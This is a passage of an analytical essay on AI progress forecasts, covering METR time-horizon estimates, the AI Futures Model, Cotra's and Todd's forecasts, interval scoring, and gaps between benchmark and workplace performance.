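From METR's findings, Lifland and colleagues estimate a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the group's most aggressive, gave a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, between 1.15 and 1.3 times.

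The model erred in the opposite direction from the one titotal had warned about. It included the right mechanism but made it too weak. Its makers have looked for the reason but have not yet reached a firm conclusion about which parameters or equations to change.

The size of the miss depends on METR's estimate. With the all-developer figure of 1.4 and the same 80% share, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.3, at the top of Greenblatt's range. METR's estimate is too uncertain to completely overturn even a doubtful forecast.

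A speed-up in overall progress also implies a much larger speed-up in the researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the speed-up in labour needed to double the pace of overall progress. Progress comes from software and training compute together, so if training compute grows as before, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Better software in turn comes from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress scales with the square root of labour, so the labour speed-up has to be the square of the software speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the labour speed-up at 4 to 9 times. It might be 10 times today, because ideas have been getting harder to find during the past months of fast progress. Anthropic's staff informally report 12 times.

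The match is less impressive than it looks, because the answer depends heavily on the labour exponent. With Kwa's growth rates, software progress must be 2.6 times as fast to double overall progress. That requires 6.7 times as much labour with Cotra's exponent of 0.5, 15 times as much with 0.35, the top of Kwa's range, and about 90 times as much with a value in the middle of that range. If Kwa's middle value were right, AI could hardly be responsible for most of the doubling, and something else must have sped up too.

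Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR excluded faster growth in training compute as a major cause of the speed-up, but that compute for experiments remains a likely one. With the middle values in Kwa's equation, four times the expected experiment compute would produce the whole speed-up without any help from AI. This matters for the forecast because buying more hardware doesn't create a feedback loop in the way that better AI researchers do.

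### Six methods and one company

After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo's median had been 2031 in December 2025 and about the end of 2028 in August. The group supported the new forecast with several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
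| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software can improve itself without more hardware | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping simulations with a 1.7 times speed-up | February 2027 |

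The last method filters the existing model's simulations without changing the model. It predicts the fastest progress because simulations that reach a speed-up of 1.7 times by November mostly have AI with good research taste already, typically on a par with a median human researcher. They also include further automation. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the remaining simulations were slower.

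Filtering on 1.7 treats METR's estimate as exact, which makes the date too early. Suppose 4% of the simulations have a speed-up near 1.7 and 30% have one near 1.3, and that METR's evidence is three times as likely in the faster simulations. The slower simulations should still get 71% of the combined weight because there are so many more of them, but the filter discards them all. The group's doubts about the unfiltered model are a good reason to trust its 4% less, but they also apply to the simulations the filter keeps.

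Most of the dates fall within a year of one another, but this agreement isn't strong support because the methods mostly aren't independent. Several take the recent acceleration from METR's assessment, and others extend Anthropic's own figures for automation or reports from its staff. A peculiarity of Anthropic's past year, or a flaw in how it measures its models, would shift nearly all the dates in the same direction.

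If *k* estimates have the same variance *s*² and each pair has correlation *ρ*, their average has variance

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging estimates from six methods cuts the standard deviation by 59% if their errors are independent, but by only 9% if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8.

In August, the group added two ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive, because forecasters disagreed so much about the time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the one the group favoured, which extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, guessed that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and assumed that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival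 date of about May 2028.

The other new method extrapolates the leading company's revenue. Trends in several companies' combined revenue can be misleading. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds that the frontier companies' combined revenue growth rose from 3.2 times in 2024 to an annualised 8 times in 2026. OpenAI was growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic 10 times, so total growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even without either company growing faster. The AI Futures Project avoids this effect by using a single company, and it also assumes that Anthropic's growth will slow.

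Kokotajlo was struck that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave "basically the same answer, independently", and became slightly more confident. According to a footnote, the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen parameters to fit their existing views. Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting the uplift parameters.

The three methods also shared the rest of the model. Each sets only how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and the same projections of computing power, labour and software progress then convert that amount into a date. In August those projections started from a growth rate of 15 ECI points a year. METR's figure for Anthropic's internal models, on the company's version of the index, was nearly twice that. All three methods used the same growth rate, so they could agree with one another even if it was too low.

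The step from automating AI research to automating other work has even less support. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, while sceptics mainly doubt that automated researchers could quickly produce AI that is good at everything else. Collecting data in other fields might take years, however fast the research goes. The AI Futures Model treats that step as just another milestone on the same scale, so faster early progress automatically makes it arrive sooner. METR's assessment does not test this assumption.

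## How past AI forecasts compared with what happened

The AI Futures Model underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026, and most other recent AI forecasts were also too low. Forecasters often wrongly expected progress to return to its older, slower rate. Extending the recent trend would have predicted METR's time horizon at least as well as expert judgment, while extending the long-run trend would have done worse. But most of this evidence comes from the same two years, so there are far fewer independent tests than scored forecasts.

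### Backtests on benchmark scores

In 2024 David Owen related scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, to the computing power used to train each model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Owen found overall performance predictable, but not performance on individual tasks.

Averages are easier to predict than scores on single tasks because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If each task's score strays from its curve by 20 percentage points, independently of the others, the average over 25 tasks strays by only 4. Forecasts of one particular skill, such as breaking into computer networks, don't benefit from this averaging.

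Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting the best score on a benchmark. Two of them fit an S-curve directly:

$$y=\sigma(ax+b)$$

Here *y* is the score and *x* is either the release date or the logarithm of training compute. The other four first predict a model's general ability, *z*, and then convert that into a score:

$$z=cx+d, \qquad y=\sigma(ez+f)$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *y* = *σ*(*ecx* + *ed* + *f*), the same kind of S-curve as before. The extra step therefore doesn't change the shape of the forecast, but it allows more data to be used in estimating it. Scores from every model can be used to estimate how ability translates into a score, although only the few frontier models can be used to estimate how fast ability is rising.

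The researchers measured a model's general ability with PC-1, the single number that best summarises its scores across many benchmarks. They also used its Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers.

They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. These were the typical errors for frontier models across six benchmarks, in percentage points:

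| Predicted from | Directly | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave the two best results, which is useful because companies now rarely publish their training compute. For models in general, though, it was the worst of the four predictors that Pimpale and colleagues tried. Companies often release small, weak models, so release date predicts the performance of the best available model much better than that of a typical one.

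These errors are hard to apply to a forecast for next year because there were so few models that some test periods were only two months long. The better methods also differed so little that a few unusual models could have changed their ranking.

### A fitted curve against 421 people

Pimpale and colleagues also used release date and Elo to publish real forecasts for January 2026, one set for a simple setup with basic tools and another for the best public setups. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports what happened by the end of 2025, along with the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed about a year earlier.

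| Benchmark | Curve, simple setup | Curve, best setup | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Cybench consists of tasks from cybersecurity competitions. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts. The results are the best publicly reported scores, so they are most fairly compared with forecasts for the best setup, where those exist.

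On the first two benchmarks, the curve and the human forecasters made nearly the same errors in the same direction. The curve was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. Its average error of 11 points was a little worse than its backtest error of 9.5 points, but that is not surprising for a forecast eleven months ahead.

Epoch AI guesses from the written explanations that respondents' Cybench forecasts were off partly because they didn't extrapolate the existing trend. That can't explain most of the error, since extrapolating the trend gave 66%, only 4 points closer to the actual score. Many respondents also thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking ability.

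People did much better on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted almost all their curves to models that predated reasoning training, and warned that their forecasts might therefore be too conservative. Many survey respondents knew about o3, an early reasoning model, and some argued that reasoning models would be well suited to RE-Bench's problems. People can account for such news before there are enough data points to change a fitted curve.

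Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to match the experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI did so by the end of 2025, in the first five months of that interval. The interval was correct, but it spanned nearly eight years, which made it hard to get wrong and of little use to a planner.

The survey's other forecasts varied in accuracy. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but they reached $30.4 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

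The revenue miss also shows the risk of extrapolating past growth. Many respondents assumed that revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Although the survey had given them an outdated starting figure, even threefold growth from the correct one would have produced only $19 billion.

These respondents weren't typical forecasters. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited them mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, the group underestimated revenue by half.

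### Earlier human forecasts

Earlier forecasts were further off. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised forecasts of the best score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by mid-2022 and just over 50% by 2025. A Google model reached 50% in mid-2022, three years earlier than forecast.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical events) gave about a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts in the field gave about 9%. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025.

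Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI's future, concluded in 2023 that progress in language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that participants in a cash-prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. Their errors were therefore not simply a result of pessimism about AI.

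Six years before ChatGPT, a survey asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with what happened and judged the overall pace they predicted "just right".

### Todd's scoring of recent predictions

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and only company leaders mostly overestimated it, by a little.

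Todd had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in August 2025 and made formal, if rushed, forecasts there. These are some of Todd's predictions:

| Question | Todd's forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
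| Frontier AI companies' annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem by end of 2027 | 7% | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and FrontierMath. Most panellists expected the 80% time horizon to reach only 3 hours by the end of 2026. A December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers did worst on mathematics, with a median forecast that AI would first solve a major unsolved problem in about 2054.

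Todd's forecast of less than 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 is odd given Epoch AI's results. Several months before Todd made it, the survey's median respondent had correctly predicted 40% by the end of 2025.

Todd blames two mistakes. One was forecasting halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and the older, slower one, when progress stayed on the faster trend. The other was treating equal percentage-point gains as equal progress, when a rise from 2% to 4% can be as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

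The second mistake is easier to see in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because an S-curve in the score is a straight line in its log-odds. FrontierMath's record rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that line for another year gives 96%. Starting instead from the 24% that o3 scored in December 2024 gives 60%. The result depends heavily on the starting point, but both figures are much closer to the actual 94% than 32% was.

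Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress, and Todd's revenue forecast may also prove too high. Progress overall has been only 70 to 90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, although the scenario underestimated revenue. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt looked back on arguments that progress that year would be very fast, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by then. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

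### How to score a range

A single-number forecast such as "94%" is easy to compare with the result, but a range needs a different kind of score. The simplest is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the outcome. A forecaster's 80% ranges have the right coverage if about 80% of them contain the outcome.

Coverage doesn't measure how useful the ranges are, and a forecaster can easily manipulate it. For example, they could get 80% coverage by giving absurdly wide ranges on four questions out of five and an absurdly narrow one on the fifth.

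The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome *y* with probability 1 − *α*, it is

$$S=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,l-y)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,y-u)$$

Lower scores are better. A hit costs only the width, and a miss adds a penalty that grows with the distance.

The factor 2/*α* gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the range they actually believe. Raising the upper end by a small amount always adds that amount to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 2/*α* times that amount whenever the outcome is higher still. On average, the two effects balance when the chance of a higher outcome is exactly *α*/2. For a 60% range, *α* is 0.4, so the best upper end is the forecaster's true 80th percentile. Statisticians call a score that rewards honest forecasts in this way *proper*.

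It makes sense to score time-horizon forecasts on a log scale, with error measured in doublings. Otherwise a ten-hour error would count the same whether the horizon was 5 hours or 500.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the year-end time horizon, giving a median of 24 hours and 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The longest horizon METR had measured by then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The forecast is a good case to score because Cotra later explained the reasoning in detail.

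Cotra has since worked out what each past trend would have implied:

| Trend extended from five hours | Doubling time | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | About 3.5 months | 54 hours |

The range implies a doubling time between 230 days (growth from 5 hours to 15 in a year) and 122 days (growth from 5 hours to 40). The trend since 2024 was slightly faster than the range allowed, although Cotra had taken that trend seriously.

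Cotra's range is almost what you would get by giving the long-run trend and the trend since 2024 equal weight. If results typically fall within a factor of 1.35 of whichever trend is right, that mixture has a median of 27 hours and a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 46 hours. Like Todd, Cotra had in effect forecast halfway between the two trends.

Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR's corrected estimate of its horizon was 12 hours. In a March post, Cotra wrote that the January forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

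The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was too uncertain to show which of the three trends was right. Extended from Opus 4.5's revised time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, the trends gave between 7 and 9 hours for a model released two and a half months later. All of those values fall within Opus 4.6's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Cotra knew this and relied on other evidence too. METR had 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, including four on every attempt. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. But these projects were very precisely specified, so they may be weaker evidence about METR's usual tasks.

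Cotra also suspected that the relationship between the measured horizon and skill was about to change. A year-long project usually consists of many shorter ones that several people can share, whereas a one-hour bug fix is hard to divide. If AI agents can complete two-week tasks and pass work to one another, they might handle much longer projects without becoming more skilled, and the measured horizon would rise sharply.

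### What later measurements showed

For several months, nobody could properly check Cotra's forecast, because METR couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours and almost all of the forecast range was above that.

METR's November update used longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, which is the top of Cotra's range. The comparison isn't exact, because the tasks had changed.

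On that figure, the January forecast was better than Cotra thought in March. Its median of 24 hours was too low by a factor of 1.7, while the March guess of 100 hours would be too high by a factor of 2.5. But the year isn't over, and METR may still publish a higher figure for a newer model. If the figure doubled again, to 80 hours, the March guess would be closer.

The interval score shows how much depends on that last doubling. The table compares Cotra's range with ranges of about the same width centred on two of the trends, and with a much wider range. It treats them all as 60% ranges and gives the scores in doublings, and lower scores are better.

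| Range | Score if the record is 40 hours | Score if it is 80 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, 10 to 27 hours | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Cotra, 15 to 40 hours | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| Trend since 2024, 26 to 70 hours | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Very wide, 8 to 80 hours | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Cotra's judgment-based forecasts were clearly more accurate than extrapolations of the long-run trend. Extrapolating the trend since 2024 was as accurate as Cotra's forecast in one case and much more accurate in the other.

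### Slope, band or measurement?

Most of the error came from underestimating the growth rate. Cotra's median forecast implied a doubling time of 161 days. Using 118 days instead adds 0.8 doublings over the year, slightly more than the 0.7 doublings between 24 and 40 hours.

The starting point contributed less. Cotra dated the five-hour horizon to the beginning of January, but Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November. Correcting the date adds 0.2 to 0.3 doublings, depending on the trend. METR's upward revision of Opus 4.5's horizon adds only 0.15.

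Cotra's range was also too narrow for a forecast of what METR would *measure*. If we treat it as part of a normal distribution on a log scale, the corresponding 95% range spans a factor of about 10. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12.5, so measuring one existing model involved more uncertainty than Cotra allowed for measurement and ten more months of progress combined. METR's longer tasks have since reduced the problem, but nobody could have counted on that in January.

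Cotra concluded that forecasts one year ahead should use the previous year of data rather than the previous seven. Hilton had recommended the same rule. It would have given a forecast of 54 hours, which is between the two outcomes in the table.

### Why so many forecasts make so few tests

Todd's article covers more than a dozen predictions, and most of them erred in the same direction. This is weaker evidence of bias than it would be if the predictions were independent. A model that is good at one benchmark is usually good at others. Pimpale and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. A forecaster who misjudges how fast that factor will grow is likely to be wrong about every benchmark at once.

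The formula for averaging correlated forecasts applies to these benchmarks as it did to the six methods for predicting when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. If the forecast errors for each pair of benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8, five benchmarks provide only as much information as 1.2 independent tests, and adding more benchmarks cannot raise that figure above 1.25.

Correlated errors also affect how we should interpret coverage. Ten well-calibrated 80% ranges would almost never all miss if their errors were independent, but would all miss one time in five if their errors always moved together. A run of misses on the same side during 2025 and 2026 might therefore reflect a single surprise, that the faster trend continued.

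Small samples add to the problem. Todd counts three forecasts inside the stated ranges and two outside. Even if the five questions were independent, a forecaster with perfectly calibrated 80% ranges would miss two or more about a quarter of the time.

Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in 2021 and 2022, were surprised again in 2023, and underestimated it once more in 2025 and 2026. Three or four misses in the same direction over five years are better evidence of bias than twenty misses on different benchmarks in one year. However, these periods aren't fully independent, and people may remember surprising ones better.

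Sarma and colleagues note that the field still has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration, but their review contains another sign of bias. In successive surveys of AI researchers, the median predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year. Forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power also moved earlier. The direction of an unbiased forecast's next revision should be unpredictable, so if revisions keep going the same way, forecasters are probably reacting too slowly to what they already know.

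### Extrapolation against judgment

Neither trend extrapolation nor human judgment was consistently more accurate. On Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, a fitted curve and a crowd of interested people did about equally well. On RE-Bench, the human forecasters were more accurate because they knew about a new kind of model that barely appeared in the data used to fit the curve. On the time horizon, Cotra's judgment was more accurate than extrapolating the long-run trend, but not more accurate than extrapolating the recent trend.

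Extrapolating recent trends worked well partly because progress didn't slow down; it would have overshot if progress had. But the evidence available in January 2026 already favored using the recent trend. Kwa and colleagues had found that o3 was further above the long-run trend line than chance would likely explain, and Epoch AI had found a break in its own index. Forecasters saw this evidence but gave it about half as much weight as they should have.

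The centre of the forecasts was a bigger problem than the width of their bands. If the bands had only been too narrow, the forecasts should have missed in both directions over time, but most of the large misses on capabilities were underestimates. Widening the bands would have helped, but scoring penalises wider bands. In Cotra's case, the range from 8 to 80 hours would have included either outcome, but in both cases it scores worse than the range around the recent trend.

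## Whether the projected measure describes AI's performance at work

Many people who share METR's chart care more about what AI will do at work than about the time horizon itself. They often post the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes. But in November 2026, internal figures from OpenAI and Google suggested that AI agents there could reliably handle only tasks much shorter than the trend implies.

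### Gaps in level and gaps in slope

Suppose AI has a time horizon of 8 hours on a benchmark but only 15 minutes in a workplace, a 32-fold gap. If both horizons double every four months, the workplace horizon stays five doublings, or 20 months, behind. The benchmark horizon reaches 128 hours, or about three working weeks, after 16 months, and the workplace horizon reaches it after 36 months.

Now suppose the workplace horizon doubles only every eight months. It then takes 72 months to reach 128 hours, and the gap keeps widening:

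$$r(t) = r_0 \cdot 2^{\,t/T_b \,-\, t/T_w}$$

Here *r* is the ratio between the two horizons, *r*₀ is its present value, and *T_b* and *T_w* are the doubling times on the benchmark and at work. Over two years, the ratio grows from 32 to 256.

A forecaster can correct for a gap in level by adding a constant delay. Detecting a gap in slope takes repeated measurements at work.

### Messy tasks and other domains

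Kwa and colleagues looked for both kinds of gap within METR's tasks. They rated the tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as surroundings that change during the task or mistakes that can't be undone. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and clean ones, which suggests a gap in level but not in slope. However, no task had more than 8 of the 16 features, and the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15, so applying the result to such work is another extrapolation beyond the data.

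When METR announced the trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it acknowledged that AI couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance.

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared time horizons on different kinds of tasks, using nine existing benchmarks without running new tests. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed that success fell with task length about as steeply as in its own suite, then found the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, estimates from this shortcut were usually within 25% of those from the full method.

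Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, where an AI operates websites and desktop programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the other areas.

Computer use has since largely caught up on at least one of those benchmarks. In the original OSWorld study, people completed 72.4% of the tasks, and by the end of 2025 the best AI score was 72.6%. That study attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so part of the gap may have come from one fixable weakness.

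Tesla's self-driving system improved by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months. At that rate, performance grows 8-fold in five years, while a time horizon that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold. Driving was the only domain in METR's comparison measured by real-world results instead of a benchmark. This is a reason not to assume that real-world performance improves as fast as benchmark performance, though one example can't establish that it generally improves more slowly.

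For some tasks, a time horizon hardly makes sense. The length of a video had little effect on whether models could answer questions about it, and the price of a freelance programming job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out. It expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, because developers can cheaply run and score benchmark tasks and so can train on similar ones. METR did not know how large that gap was, or whether it affected the level or the slope of the trend.

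### Tasks that require judgment

In one of the judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

Models had improved at designing evaluations, though. A year earlier METR had rated their work "clearly below the bar", and it rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That change is hard to compare with a doubling time because the labels rank the models without measuring how many months of progress separate the two ratings, or how much more is needed before researchers would use the results. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

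### Naam's comparison with OpenAI and Google

Naam compared horizons inferred from the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the ratios were 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. For the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario, they were 111 and 114. Naam concludes that the best-known charts are badly misleading about both AI's present abilities and their future growth.

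Naam isn't generally hostile to forecasts of rapid change. The introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) describes Naam as a futurist and novelist who predicted the solar power boom long before most people expected it.

Naam gives even larger ratios for 1 September, when the ECI trend implied a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. These ratios use the best model available anywhere, whereas the ratios of 33 and 41 match each company's figure with the ECI score of the model concerned. The larger ratios therefore include the gap between the best model and the one staff were using, as well as the gap between benchmarks and work. The smaller ratios are a better measure of how well benchmarks predict work.

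The OpenAI and Google ratios also aren't independent, because both use the same conversion from the ECI to a time horizon. That conversion can give a time horizon several times too long or too short this far beyond METR's measurements, and any such error would affect both ratios.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is consistent with a short horizon at work. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

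### Are the two horizons comparable?

OpenAI published two reports on its researchers' use of AI agents. Naam's data come from the second, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which appeared in November. The first, from September and also called *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how OpenAI measured success. If the company kept roughly the same method, its measure differs from METR's in several ways:

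| | METR's original time horizon | OpenAI's September method |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A suite that METR chose | Whatever researchers gave the agents |
| Human time | Mostly timed, some estimated | Estimated |
| Success | Mostly automatic scoring | Judged by an AI agent |
| Unclear outcomes | Rare, by design | Left out |
| Human help | None | Allowed |

Some of these differences make workplace AI look better than it would under METR's rules. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Leaving out unclear outcomes probably also raises apparent performance, since AI is best at tasks with a checkable result. Other differences make workplace AI look worse, because researchers can give vague instructions or ask for something impossible, while METR removes tasks that turn out to be confusing or broken.

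The choice of an 80% success rate also makes the gap look larger. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Their 50% horizon was therefore probably a little over two hours, about 11 times their 80% horizon of 12 minutes. On METR's 2025 tasks, the two horizons differed by a factor of only four to six. On METR's latest tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of roughly 40 hours. If OpenAI's staff were using a similar model, the gap is about 20-fold at 50% success, compared with 33-fold at 80%. The comparison at 50% also avoids the ECI conversion.

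Impossible tasks could explain why success at work falls off so gradually. If a share *q* of tasks is impossible at every length, the success curve becomes

$$p = (1-q)\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. This shortens its 80% horizon by a further factor of four to six, but its 50% horizon by a factor of only about 1.5. If more than 20% are impossible, even an agent that completes every possible task has no 80% horizon. If about one task in eight were impossible, that could produce the 11-fold difference between OpenAI's two horizons. It would also, by itself, account for a factor of about three within Naam's factor of 33.

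Critics have raised this possibility with Naam. They have also suggested that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert, or that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily test the last possibility, because the company hasn't published comparable data. A success rate also doesn't show whether a request failed because it was impossible or because the AI wasn't good enough to carry it out.

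Allowing generously for these problems still leaves a gap of around tenfold, which is hard to explain. OpenAI itself reported that its models did worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original suite.

### Is the gap growing?

Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If that is right, it matters more than the 33-fold gap, because it concerns how fast the horizon is growing.

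Four months is too short to establish whether the ratio of METR's horizon to OpenAI's internal horizon is changing. At the pace in METR's November update, horizons double about every four months, so the ratio would only have doubled even if OpenAI's internal horizon hadn't grown at all. A change in the tasks could easily produce or hide a difference of that size.

OpenAI reported in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work to agents. When people respond to better agents by giving them harder problems, success rates rise more slowly than ability does. Adjusting for task length only partly corrects for this, because two tasks that would take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained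 model. If an even mix of the two shifted to three-quarters coding, overall success would drop from 52% to about 39% without any change in the agents.

The shift could also have been in the opposite direction. Monitoring of training runs grew noticeably between January and August, which would have raised the success rate. OpenAI also restricted its strongest model, Astra, to more secure research environments in August, which may have reduced how much staff used it. To measure the slope properly, OpenAI could regularly give new models a fixed sample of old requests.

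Benjamin Todd, who made one of the ECI extrapolations that Naam criticises, replied to this kind of argument in December. *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) says that people confuse being worse at something with not improving quickly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and cites progress on a benchmark of over a thousand conceptual arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety.

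Naam's 33-fold gap is consistent with that estimate, since it is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's recent pace. A forecaster who accepts both Naam's ratio and Todd's view of the slope should therefore add about 18 months to the projected dates for work. But Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Forecasts of automated AI research depend especially on research taste, so slower improvement there could delay much of what they predict.

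Epoch AI also cautions that the acceleration since 2024 may not extend to tasks that are hard to verify. There is good evidence of a large gap between AI's performance on the projected measure and its performance at work, but the evidence that the two improve at different rates is mixed and covers too little time. A forecast for next year can reasonably assume that the rates match, but one for 2030 needs to allow for a difference.

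### A vertical axis with no natural unit

Both sides of this dispute treat a ratio of horizons as meaningful. Lewis raises a more basic objection, arguing that capability has no scale with equal steps and that benchmark results may show only how models rank.

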